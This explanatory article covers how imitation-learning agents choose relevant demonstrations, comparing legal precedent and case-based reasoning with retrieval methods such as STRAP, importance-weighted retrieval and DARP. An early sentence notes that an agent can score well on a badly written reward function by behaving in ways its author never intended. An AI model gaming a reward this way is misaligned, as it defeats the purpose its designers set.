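# How imitation-learning agents decide which past demonstrations count as relevant precedent

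## Demonstrations, precedents and the question of relevance

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that operates a computer, from examples of a person or another program doing the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this person or program the expert. The expert supplies demonstrations, which are records of the situations it met and the action it took in each. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action. The policy is now usually a neural network. A situation here means whatever the agent's sensors register at a given moment, such as camera images and joint angles, sometimes with a written instruction attached.

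People use imitation learning because showing a behaviour is often easier than specifying it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two alternatives. An engineer can program the behaviour by hand, which means specifying an action for every possible state, or write a reward function and let the agent learn by trial and error which actions score well. Good reward functions are hard to write, and an agent can score well on a bad one by behaving in ways its author never wanted. A person can quickly show how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), but would struggle to express it as a formula.

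The most direct form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The network takes in a recorded situation and outputs probabilities for the possible actions, and training adjusts its weights to make the expert's action more probable. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) write the data as state-action pairs (s, a) and the training objective as finding the parameters θ that maximise the average of log f_θ(a | s) over those pairs, where f_θ is the policy.

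That objective refers only to recorded situations, but the agent will meet many others. Small errors push it into states the expert never visited, where its errors grow, a problem known as covariate shift. Even an agent that made no errors would encounter new objects and new arrangements of familiar ones. The agent therefore has to draw on demonstrations that do not quite match its situation. Gammelli and colleagues note that much of what a demonstration records has no bearing on the task. They list picking out the parts of the expert's behaviour worth imitating among the field's basic design questions and call it a central challenge.

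### A robot that clears tables

Suppose a café owner trains a robot to clear tables by giving it two demonstrations, each with a different mug. When the robot encounters a third mug, it has to determine which demonstration, if either, is relevant.

| | Colour | Contents | Side of table | Seat | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | white | empty | left | nobody seated | carry to the sink |
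| Demonstration B | blue | full | right | someone seated | leave alone |
| New case | white | full | left | someone seated | ? |

Almost anyone would leave the new mug alone, because someone is presumably about to drink from it. That reason isn't in the records. The new case matches A in colour and side, and B in contents and occupied seat, so counting matches gives a tie.

The two demonstrations also leave most of the owner's rule undetermined. Four features with two values each make sixteen possible situations, and A and B fix the action in only two of them. That leaves 2^14, or 16,384, different rules for "carry" or "leave" that agree with everything the owner showed. Under exactly half of those rules, including "carry white mugs", the agent carries the new mug to the sink. More generally, *Learning from Observation* (2025) states that more than one optimal policy can explain the same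 expert demonstrations.

More data will help only if it eliminates some of the surviving rules. A hundred more recordings of empty white mugs on the left of deserted tables would eliminate none, but one recording of an empty blue mug would eliminate half of them.

### The same problem in law and in case-based reasoning

Courts have had to decide which past cases are relevant to new ones for centuries. A precedent is a past decision that bears on how a court should decide a later case. In the common-law systems of England and the United States, a binding precedent governs later cases with the same facts. No two situations are identical, since they differ at least in time or place, so legal theorists speak of cases that are the same "in all relevant respects". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, that phrase leaves open what makes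 two cases relevantly the same. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, observe that the doctrine of precedent requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but does not specify how to determine similarity, which can shift with a person's viewpoint and desired outcome.

Rissland and colleagues were writing about case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that grew partly out of the study of legal argument. It solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. The standard account, Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), gives the example of a physician whose patient brings to mind another patient from two weeks earlier. The physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment, assuming that important symptoms prompted the memory "and not the patient's hair-color, say". The problem of relevance is how to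 distinguish important similarities from incidental ones.

A case in case-based reasoning has two main parts, a problem description and a solution (Öztürk and Tidemann, 2013, *A review of case-based reasoning in cognition–action continuum*). A demonstration has the same structure, with the situation as the problem and the action as the solution. *Toward a Case-Based Framework for Imitation Learning in Robotic Agents* proposes treating demonstrations this way. The robot stores a scooping demonstration as a case, then retrieves and adapts it when someone asks it to scoop with different containers.

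The system works through a cycle of four steps, and the café robot can follow them.

In the **retrieve** step, the system compares the new problem with the stored ones and picks the closest, or the few closest. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a common method in which each feature gets its own similarity score and the overall score is a weighted average. If a matching feature scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and the weights are equal and sum to 1, A and B both score 0.5. If the seat has a weight of 0.4 and the other three features 0.2 each, B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.4. If colour has the 0.4 weight instead, the scores are reversed. The weights, which may be set by a domain expert, a user or a learning process, therefore determine which stored problem counts as more relevant.

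In the reuse step, the system applies the old solution, adapting it where the two problems differ. If it retrieved B, the robot leaves the mug. If it retrieved A, it might adapt by carrying the full mug slowly and level, even though it should have left the mug where it was.

In the **revise** step, someone or something checks the result by trying it out or asking an expert, then repairs it. In this example, the customer objects and the owner corrects the robot.

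In the **retain** step, the system stores the new problem with its confirmed solution. The robot now has a record of a white mug on the left that it should leave alone, so neither colour nor side can explain the owner's choices on its own. The robot still can't separate the effect of a mug's contents from the effect of someone being there, because every full mug so far has had a person next to it.

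Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that several researchers questioned the assumption that the most similar case is the most useful one. They also note that how easily a feature can be obtained has no bearing on whether it predicts relevance. A robot can easily detect a mug's colour with a camera, but it matters far more whether somebody has only gone to the counter for sugar, which the robot has to infer.

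### Where an agent settles which demonstrations are relevant

In imitation learning the retrieve step can happen at three different points, and in some systems at more than one of them.

Relevance can be decided before training. An engineer often has a few demonstrations of the task at hand (the target dataset) and a large, mixed store of recordings from other tasks and places (the prior dataset). The target dataset is too small to train a good policy, but irrelevant or conflicting demonstrations in the prior dataset can make the policy worse at the task, so the engineer uses only part of it. In the usual method, which *COLLAGE* (Kumar, Dass and colleagues, 2025) describes, an encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a program retrieves the prior recordings whose embeddings are closest to those of the target demonstrations. Recordings that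 are not retrieved have no influence on the trained policy. The encoder determines which kind of similarity counts. For the task of opening a book, Kumar, Dass and colleagues found that visual similarity tended to retrieve recordings of robots opening books, while motion similarity often retrieved recordings of robots unfolding cloth. For stirring a bowl, motion similarity worked better, and visual similarity tended to retrieve scenes with a bowl in which the robot did something else, such as putting an object into it.

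An agent can also choose relevant demonstrations while it is acting. Ordinary behaviour cloning discards the demonstrations once training ends, but a retrieval policy keeps them. At each step, it looks up the stored situations nearest to the present one and works out an action from what the expert did there. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a robot controller that blends stored recordings as it runs. They point out that an engineer can trace a prediction back to the recordings behind it and change the controller's behaviour by editing the store.

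Software agents built on large language models do something similar with text. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves past cases, has the language model reuse and revise them, and retains the outcome. The language model stays fixed while the system learns which cases to retrieve. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) reports that most such work uses old cases only as examples in the model's context.

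Finally, the choice can be implicit in a trained policy's weights, with no deliberate decision and no list of retrieved demonstrations. The clearest evidence comes from *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A diffusion policy is a popular kind of robot policy that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements. The researchers trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different spot, then tested it on cups between those spots, cups sliding out of the camera's view, and scenes with distracting images. They scored each movement by how closely it followed the nearest training sequence, with 1.0 for a perfect replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two nearest sequences. In every condition, the policy almost exactly replayed one of the training sequences, even when the input was a picture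 of a cat or a dog. A policy that had learned to generalise over movements should have produced in-between movements for the in-between cups.

So this policy was in effect looking up a precedent, and it produced one whether or not any applied. The score measures recall, not whether the replayed movement was any good. He and his colleagues also limit the claim to small datasets, in a field where 50 to 200 demonstrations is typical, and accept that policies trained on much more data may generalise properly.

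In theory, every network, large or small, does something like lookup. Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) proves that any model trained by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is approximately equivalent to one that stores training examples and compares each new input to them with a similarity function, called a kernel. Roughly, the output for an input x is a starting value plus a sum of terms a_i K(x, x_i), one for each training example x_i, where K is the similarity and a_i is the weight of that example. The theorem supports the idea that a trained policy compares new situations with old ones, but the sum doesn't readily show which demonstrations determined an output. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) points out that the weights a_i also change with x, in a way that is difficult to interpret.

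Rissland (2006), writing from a case-based perspective in *AI and Similarity*, had already complained that most systems that fold similarity into weights throw the cases away, which makes it hard to work out afterwards how or why similarity was at work. Adang and colleagues note a practical problem too: deleting a bad demonstration from the files does not change a policy that has already absorbed it, unless someone also updates the policy. Careful selection before training does not solve either problem, because the selected recordings still go into a network, and training determines how much weight each one gets.

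### Where the comparison with courts is loose

Demonstrations are only partly like legal precedents. A common-law judgment typically contains the facts, the legal issue, the court's reasoning, a ruling and the result, while a demonstration contains only the facts and the result. The café owner who left the blue mug alone did not say whether the reason was that it was full, that a customer was sitting behind it, or that blue mugs belong to the staff. A later court that is unsure how far a precedent reaches can consult the original reasoning, but the robot has no stated reasoning to consult.

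Some methods try to fill the gap by inferring the expert's reasons. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from asking why. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the second question by estimating the reward function the expert seems to be pursuing. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, however, so the inferred reason is still a guess. People can also state their reasons or mark the features that count, but the usual dataset records only situations and actions.

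The other difference is in authority. A binding precedent constrains later courts even if they think it wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. A demonstration is usually just evidence of what the demonstrator wants, and it can be poor evidence. Behaviour cloning tends to hide this because it assumes, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states, that the expert acts optimally and that the data reveal the correct action for any given state. Real demonstrators get tired and make mistakes. If the owner later admits to having cleared the white mug in demonstration A by accident, the robot has no reason to follow that recording, and the engineer should remove it.

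## How a learned similarity metric picks demonstrations

In a classic case-based system, an expert can list the features of a case and give each one a weight. A robot's camera images don't come with a list of features. Each image has tens of thousands of pixel values, and moving the camera slightly changes most of them without changing anything that matters. Engineers therefore train an encoder and compare the images' embeddings instead of their pixels. The encoder still weights features, but it learns the weights during training instead of getting them from an expert's written list.

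Most work of this kind selects recordings from the prior dataset before training and adds them to the target dataset. *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (Xie, Chand and colleagues, 2025) points out that several well-known methods use different encoders but choose recordings by the same rule.

### From two datasets to one policy

The engineer first trains the encoder, usually on the prior dataset, because the target dataset is too small. A common choice is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the recording from them. Most of these methods use a variational autoencoder, which adds a training penalty that encourages a smooth arrangement of embeddings, so that nearby ones belong to similar recordings.

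A program then runs the encoder f over both datasets, which gives every pair of situation s and action a an embedding f(s, a). It scores each pair in the prior dataset by the squared distance to its nearest neighbour in the target dataset:

d(s, a) = min ‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a′)‖², taken over all pairs (s′, a′) in the target dataset

Because of the minimum, a prior recording only has to resemble one moment of one target demonstration. A recording of a robot closing a drawer can qualify for any task that includes closing a drawer.

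The program keeps the pairs that fall under a threshold ζ:

retrieved dataset = all pairs (s, a) in the prior dataset with d(s, a) < ζ

Engineers usually set ζ so that a chosen share of the prior dataset passes, such as 30% or 2.5%. Finally they train the policy π on both datasets by finding the parameters θ that maximise

α · (average of log π_θ(a | s) over the target dataset) + (1 − α) · (average of log π_θ(a | s) over the retrieved dataset)

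The weight α is typically 0.5, so the target and retrieved datasets count equally, whatever their sizes. With 10 target demonstrations and 120 retrieved ones of similar length, one target pair counts about twelve times as much as one retrieved pair. The similarity score only determines whether a pair is retrieved, so all retrieved pairs count the same, whether they closely matched a target pair or barely passed the threshold.

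### The café robot's choice as a distance

The café robot's dilemma illustrates what the distance depends on. Each feature is 0 or 1, with 1 for a blue mug, the right side of the table, a full mug and a seated person.

| | Colour | Side | Contents | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A (carry to the sink) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstration B (leave alone) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

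The weighted squared distance between two cases is the sum, over the four features, of the weight times the squared difference. Suppose colour and side each have a weight of 4, and contents and seat each have a weight of 1. The new case differs from A in contents and seat, so its distance to A is 1 + 1 = 2. It differs from B in colour and side, so its distance to B is 4 + 4 = 8. A is nearer, so the robot follows A and takes away somebody's coffee. If the weights are swapped, the distances are 8 to A and 2 to B, so the robot follows B and leaves the mug alone. The weights therefore determine which case serves as the precedent, as in the retrieve step of case-based reasoning.

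In a learned embedding, the scale of each axis acts as an implicit weight. If an encoder places white and blue mugs twice as far apart as empty and full ones, colour contributes four times as much to the squared distance as fullness does. An autoencoder may well do this because it is trained to reconstruct images, and a mug's colour covers many pixels while the coffee inside covers few, or none if the camera views the mug from the side.

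Xie and colleagues adjusted this balance for their experiments on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They gave rebuilding the image a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 in their other experiments. They also fed the encoder longer sequences of actions and more of the recent past. Every method they compared performed better, but they made the changes together, so the gain can't be credited to any single change.

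### What different encoders count as alike

The simplest approach compares single moments. *Behavior Retrieval* (Du, Nair and colleagues, 2023) trains a variational autoencoder on situations and actions together, because two situations can look the same while the tasks call for different actions. The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that has to fit a square nut onto one of two pegs. The prior dataset held 400 recordings, half of which showed the nut going onto the wrong peg. Until the arm grasped the nut, both kinds of recording scored as similar to the target demonstrations. After that, the scores of the wrong-peg recordings dropped sharply. This is the desired result, because picking up the nut is the same job whichever peg it ends up on.

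The method even did better than selecting recordings by their true task label on three tasks with a real robot. Selecting by label excludes all data from other tasks, including the useful parts. But Du and colleagues acknowledged that their metric "focuses on general visual similarity" and could miss what matters to the task, for instance when the prior recordings look very different from the target ones.

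It is also hard to tell from a single moment what the robot is in the middle of doing. In *Learning and Retrieval from Prior Data for Skill-based Imitation Learning*, Nasiriany, Gao and colleagues (2022) had already compared short stretches of behaviour, which they call skills. The encoder in their system, SAILOR, compresses each stretch of observations and actions into one embedding, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the actions from it. Another network uses the embeddings of two stretches from the same recording to predict how many time steps separate them. This pushes the encoder to represent progress through a task as well as the type of movement.

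Nasiriany and colleagues tested SAILOR in a simulated playroom, using 2.3 million recorded steps of people playing freely as the prior dataset and 30 demonstrations of each target task. For tidying the room, the policy succeeded 88% of the time when they added the most similar tenth of the candidate stretches, 55% with a random tenth, and 70% with no retrieved data, so adding randomly chosen precedents was worse than adding none. For the opposite task, setting the room up, the random tenth did as well as the most similar tenth (82% and 77%, within the margin of error). They suggest that the play data may have contained more of the behaviours that setting up requires, in which case even a random sample would be fairly relevant.

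#### Motion without appearance

Turning a doorknob and turning a tap look different but need much the same movement. In *FlowRetrieval*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) built an encoder to capture this kind of similarity. They trained a variational autoencoder only on optical flow, which records how far and in which direction the content of each pixel moves between one image and a later one. Colour and texture therefore don't affect the comparison. The researchers argue that verbal labels are too coarse for this purpose, because "open the door" covers both knobs and handles.

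They also made the nut test harder. The target demonstrations now shared their background with the wrong-peg recordings but not with the correct-peg ones, so the wrong precedents looked more similar. Behavior Retrieval and SAILOR's encoder retrieved movements towards the wrong peg, while the flow encoder mostly retrieved movements towards the correct one. Across their tasks, Lin and colleagues report success rates 27% higher on average than the best earlier retrieval method. The image-based methods sometimes did worse than training on the target demonstrations alone.

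Flow depends on where the camera stands. When Lin and colleagues retrieved from a varied public dataset with very different viewpoints, they used the retrieved recordings only to teach the policy to predict flow, not to train it on the recorded actions. Flow also doesn't capture what the robot is handling. In *STRAP*, Memmel, Berg and colleagues (2024) found that for the task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, retrieving by flow missed most of the recordings involving bowls and drawers.

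#### Matching pieces of a recording

STRAP takes its image features from DINOv2, an existing general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled pictures. These features depend strongly on which objects are present and weakly on lighting and texture. STRAP cuts each target demonstration into pieces wherever the robot's hand nearly stops, then searches the prior recordings for stretches that match each piece.

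The difficulty is that two people rarely work at the same speed. STRAP handles this with dynamic time warping, a method for aligning sequences of different lengths. Let F(o) be the features of image o. The cost of pairing frame i of the target piece with frame j of a prior recording is

C(i, j) = ‖F(o_i) − F(o_j)‖

and the program fills in a table of cumulative costs with the rule

D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

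The three options in the minimum allow either sequence to pause while the other advances. Setting D(1, j) = C(1, j) lets a match begin anywhere in the prior recording, and taking the lowest value in the last row lets it end anywhere.

Suppose each frame's features were a single number, the target piece were 1, 2, 3, and a slower robot's recording were 7, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8. The best match is the stretch 1, 2, 2, 3, which has a distance of zero because the 2 in the target piece can pair with both 2s in the recording. The program keeps the K matches with the smallest distances, spread evenly over the target pieces.

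For the bowl-and-drawer task, STRAP drew on only 5 of the 90 tasks in the prior dataset, each of which shared at least one step with the target. Memmel and colleagues report that STRAP, with K fixed at 100, averaged 46% success over ten LIBERO tasks. Training on the target demonstrations alone averaged 38%, and Behavior Retrieval and FlowRetrieval each averaged about 33%. Comparing single frames by the same DINOv2 features gave only 28%, so good image features were not enough without alignment over time.

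STRAP's headline figure is 58%, but it uses the best K for each task, chosen after seeing the results. With K fixed, STRAP falls short of the 52% that the researchers got by training a policy on the entire prior dataset and then fine-tuning it on the target demonstrations. The evidence from real kitchens is stronger. At the sink, on a scale that gives half marks for picking the object up, STRAP scored 61 and fine-tuning scored 27. With a prior dataset made up mostly of 5,000 recordings from a public collection, STRAP scored 63 and fine-tuning scored 9.

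#### One embedding for instruction, image and action

In *Robota-Embed*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to tell apart stages of a task that can involve the same objects and instruction but require different next actions, such as reaching towards a bowl and drawing back after filling it. A query combines the written instruction, a cropped image of the object the robot is working on and the current action. Each stored candidate combines an instruction with four seconds of video and the accompanying actions. The program ranks candidates by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings.

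Training pulls each query towards the clip that followed it and pushes it away from clips that conflict with it in task, object or action. A language model parses the instructions, and rules written by people then determine what counts as a conflict. These rules define part of what makes two recordings different.

The researchers tested the encoder on 4,000 queries against 8,000 stored clips. Its top-ranked clip came from the right recording 82% of the time, but was the exact continuation only 47% of the time. For the best general-purpose embedding models, the figures were 49% and 25%.

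To see what the similarity depended on, Liu and colleagues retrained the encoder on one of their datasets, leaving out one input at a time. Accuracy was 79% with all inputs, 77% without images, 60% without actions and 20% without language. The test favours language, because the correct clip has the same instruction as the query. But the encoder did more than match text. When they restricted the choice to clips with the same instruction, it still picked the right one 39% of the time on the LIBERO recordings, compared with 2% for guessing.

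The clip that happened to come next in a recording isn't necessarily the one that would help a robot most. The researchers therefore also gave a robot policy a retrieved video to condition on while it acted. They compared the top-ranked clip with one that GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, had picked from the retrieved candidates. The language model looked for clips that were relevant to the task and showed it being completed, a criterion that appears in none of the distances above. Over three simulated tasks the policy succeeded

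- 47.0% of the time with no reference video,
- 36.0% with a random one,
- 50.3% with the top-ranked one, and
- 56.3% with the language model's choice.

Each figure comes from 300 trials, so the gap between 47.0% and 50.3% is too small to mean much. With reranking, the policy saw the same video in all 100 trials of a task, so the reranked figure reflects only three choices of precedent. The same reranker also raised success from 43.3% to 51.0% when a general-purpose model did the retrieving. In a second experiment, a policy trained to use such references succeeded in 88.0% of trials with random references and 92.8% with retrieved ones.

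In a further experiment, a language model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robots and could consult a memory of earlier attempts. To favor useful attempts, the ranking added a bonus to the cosine similarity of those that had succeeded, and a larger bonus if they had succeeded quickly. Across five tasks, the success rate was 24% without the memory, 68% with it, and 33% when a general-purpose embedding model retrieved the attempts instead. Liu and colleagues note that the bonus is crude because a successful attempt can still contain bad moves.

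### Correcting for what the prior dataset is full of

All the pre-training methods above except STRAP measure how close a prior item is to its nearest target item. Xie and colleagues worked out what this measure means in terms of probability and found two faults in it.

Let d_i be the squared distance from a prior item to target item i. The standard rule keeps the prior item if the smallest d_i is below ζ, which is the same as requiring the largest value of −d_i to be above −ζ. Now replace that maximum with a smoothed version:

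h² log Σ_i exp(−d_i / h²)

For n target items, this quantity is at least the maximum and at most h² log n above it. As h shrinks to zero, the two become equal, which gives the standard rule.

For a larger h, the sum inside the logarithm is, apart from a constant factor, a kernel density estimate. It places a bell-shaped bump on every target item and adds up their heights to estimate how common items like this one are in the target data. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore a density estimate with infinitely narrow bumps.

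The first fault arises because, with such narrow bumps, a single target item decides the score. Suppose prior item P lies at distance 1 from one stray frame of a target demonstration and far from everything else, while Q lies at distance 1.2 from five target items. The nearest-neighbour rule prefers P because its squared distance is smaller (1 versus 1.44). With h = 1, P scores e^(−1), about 0.37, and Q scores 5 × e^(−1.44), about 1.18, so Q ranks higher, as it resembles much more of what the demonstrator did.

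The other fault remains even if the density estimate is perfect. Suppose the café robot's prior dataset contains 900 snippets of reaching for a mug and 100 of lowering one into a sink, and the target demonstrations spend half their time on each. Both kinds of snippet are equally typical of the target task, so a rule that uses only the target data gives each snippet the same chance of being retrieved, and it retrieves nine reaching snippets for every lowering one. In general, the retrieved data roughly follow the product of the target density p_target and the prior density p_prior, but the engineer wants them to follow p_target.

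The remedy comes from importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It weights each item by the ratio p_target / p_prior. Multiplying p_prior by this ratio leaves p_target, so

average over p_prior of [(p_target / p_prior) · log π(a | s)] = average over p_target of [log π(a | s)]

In the café, each reaching snippet gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each lowering snippet gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 900 reaching snippets and the 100 lowering snippets then have equal total weight, which matches their equal shares in the target task.

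Xie and colleagues' method, Importance Weighted Retrieval, estimates both densities from the embeddings and keeps the prior items with the highest ratios. It selects the top items instead of weighting them, so in the café it would take every lowering snippet before the first reaching one. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves their estimate biased. Drawing items at random in proportion to their ratios would remove the bias but could make the results more erratic.

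Their density estimate also rescales each axis according to how widely the data spread along it. If the café owner happens to record ten demonstrations with nearly identical white mugs, the target data barely vary in colour, so a recording with a blue mug gets a very low target density. The estimate cannot detect that colour played no part in the owner's decisions.

### What the correction changed

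Xie and colleagues used the same kind of encoder as Behavior Retrieval in their main comparison, so only the selection rule differed. Each simulated task had 5 or 10 target demonstrations, and the success rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Target data only (%) | Behavior Retrieval (%) | Importance weights (%) | Without dividing by prior density (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
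| Square nut, two pegs | 1 | 69 | 84 | 61 |
| Mug into microwave | 72 | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Two mugs onto plates | 54 | 81 | 87 | 93 |
| Mug on plate, pudding beside it | 21 | 33 | 45 | 41 |
| Soup and cheese | 58 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Soup and sauce | 32 | 43 | 54 | 52 |

In the mug-and-pudding task, the nearest-neighbour rule retrieved recordings of unrelated tasks that happened to include a white mug or a chocolate pudding. It also took about 40% of its data from the opening moments of recordings, because many LIBERO tasks start from similar positions. Dividing by the prior density gave those common openings less weight, and the retrieved data came more often from relevant tasks and from all stages of them.

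The bias identified by the theory is real, but the last column shows that how much it matters varies from task to task. Dividing by the prior density made a large difference only in the nut task, where it accounted for the whole improvement, since the smoothed target density alone did worse than the nearest-neighbour rule. In the mug-and-pudding task, most of the gain came from the smoothing, and with two mugs the full method did worse than the version without the division. Narrowing the bumps by half also helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

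On a real robot, with 20 trials for each method, the correction raised the number of successful trials from 8 to 14 for moving a carrot into a sink, and from 3 to 11 for a longer task with an eggplant. For putting corn on a plate, it raised the number from 2 to 9, but SAILOR's encoder with the ordinary rule reached 12.

These comparisons also show that encoder rankings do not carry over reliably from one study to another. Lin and colleagues found that flow outperformed Behavior Retrieval. Xie and colleagues, using their retuned autoencoder, found that Behavior Retrieval did better on four of five LIBERO tasks, in one case by 83% to 37%. In their tests, STRAP reached only 45% on the nut task and 19% on the mug and pudding task. STRAP compares images but not actions, which probably hurts it when the right and wrong recordings show the same nut and pegs.

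The importance-weight correction needs a suitable embedding because its density estimate adds up evidence from items at a moderate distance, and those distances have to reflect how similar the items are. Xie and colleagues tried the correction with BYOL, which trains an image encoder to give matching embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. That training does not include anything like a variational autoencoder's penalty, which makes distances between different pictures vary smoothly. Over five LIBERO tasks, average success was 58% with the nearest-neighbour rule and 56% with importance weights. The density estimate also becomes slow and unstable as embeddings get longer, so it can't be used on embeddings of 2,000 or so numbers, which a large image encoder may produce.

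### How many demonstrations to keep

A similarity metric ranks the recordings, but someone still has to decide how many to keep. On the nut task, Xie and colleagues got a success rate of 71% when they kept 20% of the prior dataset, 84% at 30%, 88% at 50% and 54% at 60%. Half of that dataset shows the wrong peg, so at least a sixth of the data retrieved at 60% comes from those recordings. That was enough to lower the success rate by 34 points from its level at 50%.

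Success on the tidying task in the SAILOR experiments has a similar peak. It was 81% when Nasiriany and colleagues kept 2% of the candidates, 88% with 10%, 76% with 50% and 46% with 90%. On their version of the nut task, Du and colleagues instead found that a threshold that was too strict hurt performance more than one that was too lenient. They advise setting the threshold according to how much of the prior dataset is likely to be relevant. The people who built the nut test knew that share exactly, but an engineer using recordings from other people's kitchens has to guess it, or try several thresholds and see which one produces a policy that works.

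A rule that keeps a fixed share or a fixed number also retrieves something whatever the prior dataset contains. Du and colleagues rescale their scores so that the most similar prior item always gets 1, which means at least that item is retrieved, even if it is not similar at all. In the mug-and-microwave task, no prior recording shows a robot putting anything into a microwave. Both selection rules retrieved their quota anyway, and both resulting policies failed by knocking the mug against the microwave.

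## How the agent acts on the demonstrations it has picked

Once an agent has retrieved a demonstration, it can copy the recorded action, adapt that action to the current situation, or ignore the demonstration. Retrieval usually returns a demonstration whether or not it applies, so an agent that can only copy or adapt will sometimes act on an irrelevant one.

### Copying the nearest demonstration

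The simplest retrieval policy is nearest-neighbour control, in which only the encoder needs training. At every time step, the agent looks up the closest stored situation and repeats the action the demonstrator took there.

Copying a retrieved action can fail because the demonstrator took it in a slightly different situation. Pfeifer and colleagues tested copying on four simulated walking robots, scored on how well they moved forward. They compared it with a weighted average of the neighbours' actions, behaviour cloning, and their own method, Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies (DARP), which adapts the retrieved actions.

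| | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
| Weighted average of neighbours | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |
| DARP | 3,546 | 4,383 | 4,894 | 5,515 |

Copying did far worse than behaviour cloning on all four. A walking robot has to correct its balance constantly, and the right correction for one lean is probably wrong for a slightly different one.

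Averaging softens this problem. The agent retrieves several neighbours and gives the closer ones more weight, for instance with

action = Σ w_i a_i, where w_i = exp(−d_i) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

Here a_i is the action recorded at neighbour i and d_i is its distance from the present situation. Averaging beat copying on every robot, but it can produce an action that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a sugar bowl stands between the café robot's hand and a mug. The owner reached past the bowl 10 cm to the left of its centre in one demonstration and 10 cm to the right in another. With equal weights, the averaged action sends the hand straight into the bowl. With weights of 0.6 for the left reach and 0.4 for the right, the hand passes 2 cm to the left of the bowl's centre and still knocks it over.

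Both demonstrations were correct, so removing bad recordings wouldn't help. Behaviour cloning has the same fault if the network outputs a single action and training minimises the squared error, because the mean of two equally common actions gives the lowest error. The usual remedy is a policy that outputs a probability distribution with several peaks. The agent then draws one action from that distribution, so it goes left or right but rarely through the middle.

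### Adapting the action to the difference

DARP keeps the retrieved neighbours but trains a network to correct each one's action before averaging.

1. It retrieves the k stored situations closest to s_q. The distance also takes in the preceding moments, with older ones counting for less.
2. For each neighbour s_i, it computes the difference s_i − s_q.
3. It feeds the network f_θ the neighbour's situation, the action a_i that the expert took there, and the difference. The network outputs a proposed action for the present situation.
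4. It averages the k proposals:

action = (1/k) Σ f_θ(s_i, a_i, s_i − s_q)

During training, the program uses each recorded situation in turn as s_q. It retrieves that situation's neighbours from the same demonstrations and adjusts θ to bring the averaged proposal closer to what the expert did. The network therefore learns how the expert's action changes with the situation.

For example, suppose a robot has to move its hand to a cup 12 cm away. In one retrieved neighbour, the cup was 10 cm away and the expert moved 10 cm. In the other, both distances were 15 cm. Plain averaging of the two actions gives 12.5 cm, which is 0.5 cm too far. The neighbours' cup distances differ from the current one by −2 cm and 3 cm. A network that has learned to subtract this difference from the recorded action outputs 10 + 2 = 12 cm for the first neighbour and 15 − 3 = 12 cm for the second.

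The averaging still helps to steady the policy. Two nearby situations share many of their neighbours, so their averaged actions can't differ wildly. Pfeifer and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the method, averaging has nearly the same effect as a training penalty on policies that act differently in neighbouring situations. Ordinary behaviour cloning has no such penalty, and its output can vary arbitrarily between recorded situations.

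#### What the tests found

Pfeifer and colleagues summarise the improvement over behaviour cloning as 15 to 46%, but this range fits their tables only loosely. The success rate rose by 15 to 48 percentage points on robot-arm tasks, and the score rose by 53% to 419% on the walking robots.

| Task | Behaviour cloning (%) | DARP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 54 | 85 |
| Close a microwave door | 29 | 45 |
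| Turn off a stove | 28 | 43 |
| Stack two cubes | 47 | 72 |
| Thread a needle through a ring | 37 | 63 |
| Put a square block on a peg | 46 | 62 |
| Screw a leg into a table (real robot) | 44 | 92 |

The real-robot figures come from 50 trials each and the others from 100. When the policies received embeddings of camera images instead of exact object positions, the gains on the last three simulated tasks rose to 31, 38 and 35 points. Most of the simulated demonstrations came from trained programs. With human demonstrations of cube stacking, DARP reached 60% and behaviour cloning 45%.

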